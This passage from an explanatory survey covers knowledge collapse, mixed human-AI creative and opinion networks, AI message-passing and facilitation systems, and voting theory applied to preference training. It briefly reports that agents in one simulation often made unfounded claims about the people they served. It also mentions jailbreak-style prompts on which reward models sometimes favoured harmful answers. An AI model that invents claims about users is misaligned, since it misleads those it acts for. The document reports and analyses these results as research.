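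GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, while the top pages from a Google search averaged 3,110. GPT-5's answers were therefore about 16% less varied than the search results. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) slightly overstates this as 18.7%, which is how much more varied the search results were than GPT-5's answers. However, Wright and colleagues treat the gap as a minimum, because they had too few search pages to measure the full variety of search.

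The models became more varied over about three years, with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 making the largest gains. Letting models consult web pages raised their average score by about 70%. This remedy depends on people continuing to write varied pages, and it helped less with some countries than others. For five of eight countries, the models' answers in English drew more on English-language Wikipedia's coverage of local topics than on the local-language version's.

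A higher variety score isn't always better, because false claims also count as variety. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones, and some of their extra variety may have been mistakes. The comparison also assumes that people read many search results or ask many versions of a question, but someone who reads one page may learn less than someone who reads one chatbot answer.

Knowledge collapse is a lasting loss of what a society knows. In Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025), this happens when people settle for cheap AI output, which tends towards the centre of the range of human knowledge, and stop looking for rarer ideas. In the paper's main simulation, making AI content 20% cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth.

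*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different route, in which people stop learning for themselves. Someone deciding how to invest needs to know about shares and bonds in general, and also what suits their own income and plans. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains that people usually learn both together, and in doing so add to the general knowledge that others can use. If AI gives good enough personal advice, people may stop making the effort to learn. In the model, general knowledge can then eventually disappear, so more accurate advice can leave people worse off, while better sharing of what people have learned always helps.

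These mathematical models show what could happen under their assumptions. The rise in the variety of chatbot answers counts against a simple forecast of steady narrowing, but it doesn't show what people know or whether they have stopped learning.

### What happened in mixed networks

Most of the homogenisation studies compare people who each used AI on their own. Researchers have to follow work through several rounds to see what happens when people and AI agents build on each other's work. Three experiments from overlapping research teams did this, with quite different results.

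In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged 25 positions in a grid. In each of 25 rounds, the member at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it. Some networks had only people, some had only GPT-4o agents, and some had both. Each person took part only once. Every network started with the same story, about a man named John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it.

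Over the first five rounds, the AI-only network had the most varied stories, but its variety then fell by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mixed network's variety rose by 0.098, and it finished with the highest score. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key in their stories. The AI agents often dropped them but drifted towards the same themes of dreams and space. The mixed network's stories combined continuity from the people with new material from the agents.

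Readers, however, rated the AI-only stories the most creative, at an average of 3.6 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the human-only stories and 2.3 for the mixed ones. The variety score also depended on which words the stories used, so two versions of the same plot could count as different. The number of contributions matches only one network of each kind, so chance may have affected the ranking.

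*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a word-guessing game in which players received a score for how close each guess was in meaning to a hidden word. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round started with the best guess from the round before. On average, 37% of the guesses in a game were distinct words when Gemini 2.5 Flash agents played every round, compared with 58% in games that mixed people and agents and 86% when one person played the whole game alone.

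The mixed groups performed best over the whole game, although groups of people caught up in the last rounds. So the greatest variety did not give the best result. AI agents stayed close to the previous best guess in 99% of rounds, even when that guess was poor. People were more willing to try something else when the score was low, and the agents then worked from the better starting points people had found. Mixing Gemini with GPT-5.1 helped much less. Those groups' average best score was 73, compared with 65 for Gemini alone and 88 for people and Gemini together.

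The gap between 37% and 86% exaggerates how much more varied people are. A person playing alone can remember earlier guesses and avoid repeating them, while an agent starting a new round sees only the best guess so far. A fairer test would show the agents all the earlier guesses.

The third experiment was about opinions. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) filled a 25-position grid with statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. In each of eight rounds, members saw nearby statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with, and revised it to suit the group better. The AI agents ran on Grok-4-Fast.

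Polarisation, measured as the variance of the statements' positions, ended at 0.20 in the mixed network, 0.45 in the human-only network and an average of 0.36 in the AI-only networks. Gaubert and colleagues call these results preliminary. They used one question and one AI model, and ran the human-only and mixed networks once each. Polarisation had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across the 21 AI-only runs, so the gap between the single mixed and human-only runs could easily be due to chance.

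### Why the results differ

Mixed groups ranked differently for variety in each experiment:

| Task | Starting point | Measure of variety | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing stories | One shared story | Differences in wording | Most varied by the end |
| Finding a word | A hidden target | Share of guesses that were different | Between AI agents and people |
| Revising opinions | Opposing statements | Spread between for and against | Least varied |

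The starting points account for much of this. The stories began identical, so they could only become more varied. The opinions began almost as far apart as the measure allowed, and the instructions asked for statements the group would accept, so nearly any change would bring them closer together. In the word game, good guesses had to be close to the same target, so a group that guessed well would lose variety.

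Variety also depends on whether members copy or change what they receive. In the story network, people preserved the original plot by copying it, while the agents' changes added new material. But changes add variety only if they go in different directions. The AI-only stories moved far from the original and then became more like each other.

The length of an experiment can change its conclusion too. If the story experiment had stopped after five rounds, AI agents working without people would have looked like the best source of variety. Doshi and Hauser tested only one round, in which no writer saw another's story and all the AI ideas came from one model. None of these experiments included the slowest part of the feedback loop, retraining a model on what the group had produced.

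### When less polarisation means lost disagreement

In the opinion experiment, each statement counted as 1 if it supported the claim about red meat, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. A grid with 14 statements in favour and 11 against has a variance of 0.99. By the end, the mixed network had no opposing statements left, so its final variance of 0.20 could mean either that the group mostly accepted the claim (18 statements in favour and 7 neutral) or that it mostly avoided taking a side (7 in favour and 18 neutral).

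The neutral category also included statements that presented both sides. A statement that red meat may be harmful, followed by the best reason to doubt it, would count as 0, and so would advice to eat a varied diet, although only the first preserves the losing view. A fall in polarisation therefore can't show whether a group has understood its disagreement or stopped mentioning it.

The instructions make the result even harder to interpret, because members had to predict what the group would accept rather than say what they believed. When Gaubert and colleagues told AI agents to give their own opinions, average polarisation ended at 0.57, compared with 0.36 under the original instructions. Some of the agents' apparent agreement therefore came from those original instructions.

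Researchers could test whether mixed networks judge better by using questions with known answers and starting some networks with the right answer in the minority. A network that judges well should move towards that answer, whereas one that only seeks agreement should usually settle on the most common initial view. Members could also state their opinions privately before the first round and again a week after the last. If the public statements converge but the private ones don't, members are withholding dissent. If both converge, researchers would still need to ask what changed people's minds.

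The private opinions would still be informative on questions of value. Researchers could also show the final statements to people who hold the view that disappeared and ask whether the statements include their reasons. The chatbot panel could check its own policy this way if it kept each member's first draft. If the parent objected to detailed dosing advice and the objection is missing after five rounds of AI-assisted editing, the panel should ask the parent whether someone answered the objection or the editing removed it.

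## AI as a go-between and facilitator in human discussion

In the mixed networks described so far, AI agents added their own ideas. Designers can also limit an agent to passing what people say between conversations, or to running a discussion by summarising it and calling on quiet members. Louis Rosenberg, who sees linked human groups as a safer route to superintelligence, has built a system called Conversational Swarm Intelligence that passes messages between conversations.

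The system addresses a problem with large groups, which know more than small ones but can't hold a conversation. If 241 people take turns for four minutes, each gets about a second. In separate groups of five, they would get 48 seconds each, but no group would learn what the others had worked out. Rosenberg (2025) argues in *Collective Superintelligence* that polls are a poor substitute for conversation because they collect people's preferences without their reasons and tend to return whatever most people already think.

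### How many rooms become one conversation

A session runs as follows:

1. The software divides people into chat rooms of four to seven. In Rosenberg's account, groups of more than about 10 to 12 stop discussing and start giving monologues.
2. An AI agent in each room reads the conversation and picks out the main proposals and the reasons for and against them.
3. A matching program decides where each point goes. It looks for rooms that haven't received anything for a while, and chooses the point most likely to challenge what the room has said so far.
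4. The agent in the receiving room makes the point in the first person, as another member would, in words meant to show how strongly the original room felt.
5. People respond, and the agents can pass their responses on in turn.
6. When time runs out, the software estimates from the chat how strongly people support each option, and works out the group's answer from that.

*Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, by Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, describes the matching program. The agents that carry messages contribute no facts or opinions of their own.

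In a group of 35, each person talks directly to only four others, so the network of people is sparse. But the seven rooms are densely connected, because the matching program can send a point from any room to any other. News can therefore reach everyone in one transfer.

Rosenberg expects small rooms to limit the influence of people who talk loudest or first. A domineering speaker who would reach 74 others in a single meeting of 75 reaches only four in a room of five, unless an agent passes their point on. Each of the fifteen rooms also has its own first speaker, so the whole group doesn't start from one person's idea. In an early test with 48 people, those in linked rooms produced 51% more content than those in a single chat room, and the gap between the most and least talkative people was 37% smaller. This supports the claim about domineering speakers, but it doesn't show that the group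 made better judgments.

Separate rooms offer less protection against errors that people already share, because all fifteen may start with the same mistake. The links between rooms can also make support for a claim look broader than it is. If a claim spreads from one room to a second, and then reaches a third from both, people in the third room hear it twice and can't tell that it has only one source.

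### What the developer's studies found

Rosenberg's company, Unanimous AI, ran or co-ran all the main studies of the system. The first test of its accuracy was *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), in which 241 people saw a photograph of a jar of gumballs. They chose one of ten totals in a survey, and also discussed the question for four minutes in 47 linked rooms.

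In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) gave groups of about 35 people a standard IQ test in which they had to work out the missing piece of a visual pattern. The groups had four minutes for each question. For comparison, 35 other people took the test alone, and the researchers used their answers to simulate a vote.

The third study, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), used a harder planning problem. Groups of 25 to 30 American football fans chose five players for a fantasy team on a fixed budget. They did this once a week for 11 weeks, first alone and then in linked rooms.

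| Task | Linked rooms | Separate answers combined | Typical individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumballs: error | 12% | 25% | 55% |
| IQ test: correct answers | 80.5% | 64.1% | 45.7% |
| Fantasy football: points | 86.8 | 74.2 | 77.2 |

The middle column is the more useful comparison because it stands in for an independent vote. Linked rooms did better than the combined answers on all three tasks, but each result has other possible explanations.

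The gumball result comes from one estimate of one jar. Becker and colleagues found that ordinary chat can also improve a group's average, so a single improvement is weak evidence that linking rooms helps. The software also gave more weight to options that people argued for more strongly, unlike the survey average.

In the IQ study, discussion within each room could explain the whole gain. On the harder half of the questions, individuals were right 29.5% of the time and linked groups were right 70.1% of the time. Suppose each person has a 29.5% chance of seeing the pattern, independently of the others, and anyone who sees it can always convince the room. A room of five would then be right 83% of the time without hearing from any other room. Real rooms would do worse, because some questions are too hard for nearly everyone, but discussion within a room could still produce a large gain without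 links between rooms.

The combined answers were a weak baseline in the football study. They scored less than the median individual, because picking the most popular choice for each position separately isn't a sensible way to spend a budget. The linked groups also beat 66% of the individuals' own teams, which is a fairer test, but the groups' members had already attempted the task once.

None of the three studies included a condition in which people talked in the same small rooms with the agents switched off, so it's impossible to tell how much the links contributed. The studies also didn't vary how many other rooms each room received information from, so they can't show whether dense links work better than sparse ones. Rosenberg's 2025 review lists no replication by an outside team.

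The brainstorming study, which Unanimous AI ran with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, compared a single chat room with 15 linked rooms. Two groups of 75 people spent 12 minutes thinking of new uses for traffic cones and another 12 on toilet plungers, using one format for each task. The groups used the formats in opposite orders. Of the 147 people who completed a survey afterwards, 75% preferred the linked rooms, and over 80% felt more heard in them. But a single chat room with 75 people is a weak baseline, and Rosenberg and colleagues measured only what participants thought of the experience. They didn't assess the quality of the ideas or count how many were different.

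More recent work on forecasting is also only suggestive. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 to 30 fans predict 50 basketball games after adjusting for the bookmakers' expected margin, which makes each game close to a coin toss. The groups were right 62% of the time. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

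### What the agents leave out

In the brainstorming study, agents passed points between rooms every 30 to 60 seconds, so a room would have received about 12 to 24 points in 12 minutes. That is only one or two points from each of the other 14 rooms, so the agents had to leave out nearly everything the 70 people in those rooms said.

Suppose the company with the chatbot consults 75 people in this way. In one room, a paramedic mentions that pills sold locally as one drug often contain another. The others care more about legal liability and favour a strict refusal policy. In the gumball study, agents passed on a room's top choices and the top reasons for them. An agent that followed this rule would report the refusal policy and the worry about liability, so the other 70 people would never hear about the pills.

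This is how groups fail on hidden profiles, with an extra step at which a fact can get lost. If the right policy depends on two such facts from different rooms, and each has an independent 40% chance of being both mentioned and passed on, both get through only 16% of the time.

The newer matching program may handle objections better because it selects points to challenge the receiving room. A minority view could then reach more people than it would if points were selected by popularity alone. But the IQ study describes agents that choose content by how much confidence and conviction they detect in a room. Those agents would give a low rank to a fact that one person mentions once, hesitantly, even if it should settle the question.

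Research gives some reason to worry that AI summaries underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models on summarising 1,000 opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. Contributors had marked whether they thought their view was in the minority. Every model represented the minority opinions less well than the rest. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) discusses a related fault called opinion smoothing, in which a summary merges different views into one overall sentiment. An agent that has to reduce five people's conversation to one remark has even less room to keep their views distinct.

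Some of the damage is avoidable. Unanimous AI's software records every claim that people make, so an organiser can look for lost objections, though only after the group has made its decision. During the discussion, agents could pass on facts separately from conclusions, which worked best for teams of AI agents on hidden profiles. They could also show who made each point. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) examines decisions that language models make from notes on a group discussion, with tags identifying the participants who made each statement. Similar tags would let people in a discussion see whether a claim came from one person or forty.

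Researchers could test the design by giving a decisive fact to one person and counting how many rooms it reaches. They could compare linked rooms with unlinked ones, and with rooms that all see a plain list of every fact anyone has mentioned. If rooms with the list do as well as linked rooms, the group doesn't need an agent to choose which facts to pass between rooms.

### Facilitators that draw people out

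A facilitator works inside a group and tries to get its members to share more. Alsobay and three colleagues at Microsoft Research ran the largest test of an AI facilitator on a hidden profile task, and preregistered their plan. They put 1,475 people in 281 groups, each with five decision-makers, and asked each group to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event.

There were 30 facts about the cities. When each positive fact counted as one point and each negative fact as minus one, the best city scored 6 and its main rival 2. But the facts on each member's sheet made the rival look best. The groups had ten minutes to discuss the choice by text, and members could see their own sheets throughout.

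The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions. Some groups had no help. Others saw a single message at the start that people might have different information and should share it. In a third set, a sixth participant served as an untrained human facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o as facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds and replied when addressed. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of pros and cons, but neither saw the facts about the cities.

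| | No help | One message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no help | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Groups whose mentioned facts favoured the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned significantly more facts than groups in any other condition. It seems to have achieved this mainly by bringing in people who would otherwise have added nothing. It addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some participants liked being addressed by name, while others felt singled out. Participants also found GPT-4o more distracting than a human facilitator, understandably, since its messages averaged 79 words and the human facilitators'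 averaged nine.

The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. Conditions differed in how often groups chose the best city, but the differences could all be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, a rough calculation puts GPT-4o's effect on that rate between a fall of 23 percentage points and a rise of 7, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

The last row of the table helps explain why. Choosing by a simple count of the facts mentioned would have given the best city in 60% of the groups without help and 63% of those with GPT-4o, so the extra facts hardly changed which city had the stronger case. The groups also often didn't choose the city with the stronger case. Their choices depended much more on what they had heard about the rival than on what they had heard about the best city, as one would expect if members were still judging everything by their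 first preference.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* found that facilitated groups agreed on the right candidate much more often. Its experiment used a newer model and a more selective method. After each message in the chat, GPT-5 rated how useful a summary, a prompt or a counterargument would be, and it intervened only if one scored above 70 out of 100. Groups had either one facilitator that addressed everyone or a private facilitator for each member.

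Groups made the same number of correct decisions with private facilitators as with a shared one, and neither kind led them to mention many more of the private facts. Of the six private facts about the right candidate, groups mentioned an average of 1.7 without a facilitator, 1.9 with private facilitators and 2.3 with a shared one. Only the increase with a shared facilitator was statistically significant.

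Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers scored success. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and facilitation made unanimous votes much more likely. In some groups without a facilitator, only two members may have voted for the right candidate, which would count as a failure here but as a success in a majority vote.

The task was also easier because each of the three members had information favouring a different one of the three candidates, so one member had reason to prefer the right candidate from the start. In the Microsoft experiment, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city. Initial disagreement helps groups on hidden profiles even without AI, and a facilitator may be better at helping a group examine a disagreement than at creating one. The experiments also differed in model, group size and the timing of messages,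 so this explanation still needs a direct test.

People's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a facilitator has helped. In the Microsoft experiment, groups in all four conditions thought they had done well, although most had chosen the wrong city. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities, and their average rating for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either of two kinds of AI facilitator. People in groups this small may already feel heard, whereas those in the brainstorming study were comparing small rooms with a crowd of 75.

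### Agents that look things up

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that could supply facts every member of a group lacked, which a facilitator with no knowledge of the subject can't do. The researchers, most of them from Unanimous AI, asked groups of four or five baseball fans to forecast games. In half of the discussions, an agent followed the conversation, searched the web for information it judged to be missing, and posted what it found.

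Groups with an agent picked the winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% for groups without one. That difference is borderline statistically significant, but a finer measure that accounted for the predicted margin and the difficulty of each game showed a clearer benefit. The agents wrote 18% of the messages, and people talked as much as they did without an agent.

The agents did not help when groups had to predict whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' figure. Schumann and colleagues suggest that people need some skill at a task before they can use the extra facts. That is plausible, since even the groups without an agent did no better than guessing on these questions. But the agents' effect could have differed between the two kinds of question by chance.

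Rosenberg proposes adding such an agent to every linked room and expects each to contribute different facts. Agents that run on the same model may instead search for the same things and bring the same mistaken web page into every room. The rooms would then appear to confirm each other when they shared what they had found. Schumann and colleagues tested separate small groups, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

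### One agent for each person, or one for everyone

People increasingly bring their own AI assistants to shared work. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, participants rated shared facilitators higher than private ones on seven of eight questions, and some participants with private facilitators disliked that members got different messages. But these facilitators only helped people talk, and the choice between shared and private AI matters more when agents act on people's behalf.

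Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied this in simulations with no human participants. They wrote 77 scenarios in which several users' requests compete for something they share, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In each scenario, they compared one agent that served everybody with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

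| Simulated task | Measure | One shared agent | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Getting code approved before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Booking urgent patients, with facts spread over several calls | Success rate | 85% | 70% |

In a fourth task, agents placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The shared agent honored the request about twice as often as the teams did.

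The teams failed in several ways. On the computing budget, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. On the joint orders, the request nearly always reached the inbox of the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it in only about half to two thirds of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honored the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in reruns without the block.

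Agents sometimes did better when they communicated less. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they couldn't message each other and 70% when they could. Without messages, they could still pass on information through a shared calendar and patient notes. This fits the results on hidden profiles, where a shared record of facts did better than ordinary debate.

Separate agents can also work well with the right procedures, but someone has to take responsibility for the joint result. Clear rules about when and how to book a patient raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the shared agent, which didn't have the extra rules. On the computing budget, adding a team leader told to put the most valuable work first let Claude teams with four or eight users overtake the shared agent.

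The researchers could score the outcomes of these tasks, but a discussion often has no outcome that can be scored. If a shared agent misunderstands the parent on the chatbot panel, it will misrepresent the parent to everyone, and there will be no other agent to object. Personal agents aren't necessarily more faithful. On the joint orders, an AI judge found that 58% of Opus 5 team runs included a claim about a person that the agent had no basis for, although the researchers didn't check the judge's verdicts against human ones.

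The panel could use one shared agent to keep a record that everyone can see, and let each member correct the agent's version of their facts and objections before it reaches the others. Six people could do this without much trouble, but in linked rooms where agents pass on a point every 30 to 60 seconds, people would have to check the agents' wording while trying to follow the conversation.

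## Why combining values differs from combining facts

Even with a perfect record of what everyone thinks, a group still has to work out what to decide. It can treat members' differences about a fact as errors and try to cancel them out, but when members disagree about a value, it's possible that nobody has made a mistake.

Suppose the panel asks how many teenagers would have to read a dosing guide before the harm outweighed the benefit of preventing one fatal overdose. The parent answers 10 and the charity worker 1,000. The average is 505, which neither would accept. Unlike the ox's weight, this number may have no true value, in which case there is no error for averaging to reduce.

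Giving some people more influence also needs a different justification for values than for facts. The toxicologist's knowledge is a good reason to give extra weight to their estimates of dangerous doses, but a poor reason to give them more say over how much risk to a child is acceptable.

### Whether moral judgments can be mistaken

Some philosophers hold that moral judgments are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. A more modest view is that a moral judgment is better informed if it rests on facts, fits the person's other judgments, and is one the person would still hold after hearing from the people it affects. Pooling knowledge can improve moral judgments in this sense even if there are no moral truths, as when the parent learns what users do after being refused.

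If there are moral truths, the jury theorem could apply to moral questions too, but its conditions may not hold. People who grew up in the same culture can make the same moral mistakes, and so can language models that learned from the same text. For centuries, most people in many societies accepted slavery, so polling more of them would only have made a wrong majority verdict more likely.

A group can't check its members' moral track records either, because it has no list of correct answers to compare them with. So even someone who believes in moral truth has a reason to preserve minority arguments, since the minority may be right. Sceptics about moral truth reply that two people could know all the facts, reason consistently and still weigh an adult's survival against a child's safety differently. The panel can't wait for philosophers to settle this, so it needs a way to combine views that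 still differ after discussion.

### Three policies and no winner

Suppose three members of a group rank three policies for a chatbot. It could refuse all questions about taking drugs, give general warnings, or give detailed advice on doses. One member, a charity worker, ranks general warnings last because they might make people feel safe without telling them what is dangerous.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
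|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Refuse | Warn | Advise |
| Toxicologist | Warn | Advise | Refuse |
| Charity worker | Advise | Refuse | Warn |

When the panel votes on the policies in pairs, refusing beats warning, warning beats advising, and advising beats refusing, each by two to one. Whichever policy the panel adopts, a majority would prefer another. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after its discoverer, who also proved the jury theorem.

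A chairperson could use the cycle to choose the outcome, because the policy left out of the first vote always wins. For example, if the panel first votes between refusing and warning, refusing wins and then loses to advising.

With three people and three options, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of strict rankings (about 6%) produce a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's preferences are random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of options grows. That could matter for a chatbot, which can answer a question in countless ways. But real preferences aren't random, and *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) cites several researchers who argue that cycles are rare in practice.

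### Arrow's theorem and the ways around it

Majority voting isn't the only rule that runs into trouble. The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking while meeting some modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five in their modern form:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
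- It always produces a ranking, which may include ties but never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator, meaning a member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- The group's ranking of two options doesn't change when members change their minds only about other options.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when a group has more than two options. Majority voting between pairs of options fails the second condition, as the panel's cycle shows. A rule can still work well for most of the rankings people actually have, so the theorem doesn't mean that every group decision is arbitrary.

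One way around this problem is to use more information than rankings provide. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2 points, but multiplying people's scores favours the first answer, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Arrow doubted that comparing scores between people makes sense, since nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh another's. People can also exaggerate their scores.

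A group can also do better if its members' preferences share a structure. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be put in one order, such as from strict to permissive, so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such people never produces a cycle, and that the median of their favourites wins. On the panel, only the charity worker breaks the pattern, by ranking the middle policy, warning, last. If the charity worker ranked warning second, it would beat each of the other policies by two to one.

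Finally, a group can give up one of the conditions. If it doesn't insist on a ranking, it can choose by lottery. A maximal lottery sets the odds so that no other option or lottery would beat it on average in a majority comparison. In the panel's cycle, each policy would get a one-third chance. That treats the three members equally, but a company may not want to choose its answer to a dangerous question at random.

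Even a rule that avoids the problem in Arrow's theorem may fail to protect individual rights. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a related theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to AI training. If a rule accepts all possible preferences and respects unanimous ones, it can guarantee at most one person the final say over a matter private to them.

### Accepting the reasons but not the conclusion

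Groups often need to give reasons for a decision, which creates another problem. Suppose three members agree that the chatbot should refuse a question if and only if two premises are true: the AI can judge this harm reliably, and such harm justifies refusal.

| Member | The AI can judge this harm reliably | Such harm justifies refusal | The AI should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
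| Charity worker | Yes | No | No |
| Toxicologist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group's majority views can be inconsistent even when each member's views are consistent. In the discursive dilemma, majorities accept each of two premises, yet a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no rule can always avoid such inconsistencies if it accepts any consistent set of views from each member, counts members equally and decides every statement in the same way, using only the votes on that statement.

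The chatbot refuses if the panel votes only on the premises and accepts whatever follows, but not if the panel votes only on the conclusion. Voting on the premises gives the company reasons it can publish. It also separates a factual question, which the panel could answer by testing the AI, from a question of values. But it produces a refusal that two of the three members oppose, and the charity worker could block that refusal by pretending to doubt the AI's reliability.

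An AI facilitator that summarises a discussion point by point could easily hide the problem. It could accurately report that most members accept each premise, then draft a refusal policy as though most accepted the whole argument, when only the lawyer does. To avoid this, the summary would need to show which combinations of views people hold as well as how many accept each statement.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) describes a condition under which the dilemma doesn't arise. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, for every statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of members is odd, the majority's views then match those of the person in the middle, so the majority's views are consistent. The three members in the table can't line up this way.

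### How preference training counts votes

AI developers also combine values when they train language models on human feedback. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A separate reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern and colleagues point out that this method treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion, although disagreement may reflect a real difference in values.

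The usual formula predicts that the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)), where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the answers' scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters have different values, the scores put answers in the same order as a Borda count. This voting rule ranks each option by how often people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

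An example adapted from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows how this differs from majority rule. Three of five raters rank refusing first, warning second and advising third. The other two rank warning first, advising second and refusing third.

| Policy | Prefer it to refusing | Prefer it to warning | Prefer it to advising | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
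| Warn | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Advise | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Warning gets the highest score, although most raters put refusing first. Warning may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But if the developers left out detailed advice, which is nobody's first choice, and raters compared only refusing and warning, refusing would win. So the developers' choice of which answers to show can decide which one the model learns to prefer. Halpern and colleagues add that several near-copies of one answer can also change the scores, and language models produce such copies easily.

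Raters who understand the method can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three raters who favour refusing falsely rank warning last, the averages become 60% for refusing, 50% for warning and 40% for advising, so refusing wins.

Replacing the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training can also reverse the result. This looks like routine data cleaning, and many developers do it, according to Halpern and colleagues. In this example, refusing would then win both of its comparisons and come first.

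Pooled comparisons can hide how strongly people disagree. An even split between two answers produces the same data whether the raters are nearly indifferent or strongly favour opposite answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If mentioning the grant makes each of 80 wealthier users 1 point worse off and each of 20 poorer users 10 points better off, the net gain is 120 points, but users prefer leaving it out by 80 to 20.

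To detect hidden disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues had reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour, a standard reward model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 25% of the time. The rate was 13% for a model that predicted a range and rated each answer by the bottom of its range. That model was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66% compared with 68%). Using the bottom of the range is cautious, but it would also count against an answer that matters greatly to a few people if others dislike it.

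Later work has limited the Borda result without overturning it. The proof assumes unlimited data, and *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that it applies only if the reward model can give any answer any score. Real reward models have to generalise from the answers they have seen, so the score for one answer affects the scores for others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first, which a Borda count would never do.

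Developers could also ask each rater for two comparisons instead of one. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, this is enough to reveal what types of people are in the group. Developers could then choose openly whether to favour the highest average or the broadest approval.

### When linked agents revise their preferences

Reward models combine preferences once, before the language model learns from them. In a network of AI agents, preferences can also combine as the agents react to each other, without anyone choosing a voting rule. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) works out which rule such a network follows. In Vojnović's model, each agent repeatedly shifts towards the answers it prefers while staying close to what its neighbours currently favour. Unlike in DeGroot's model, there may be no true answer for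 the group to find.

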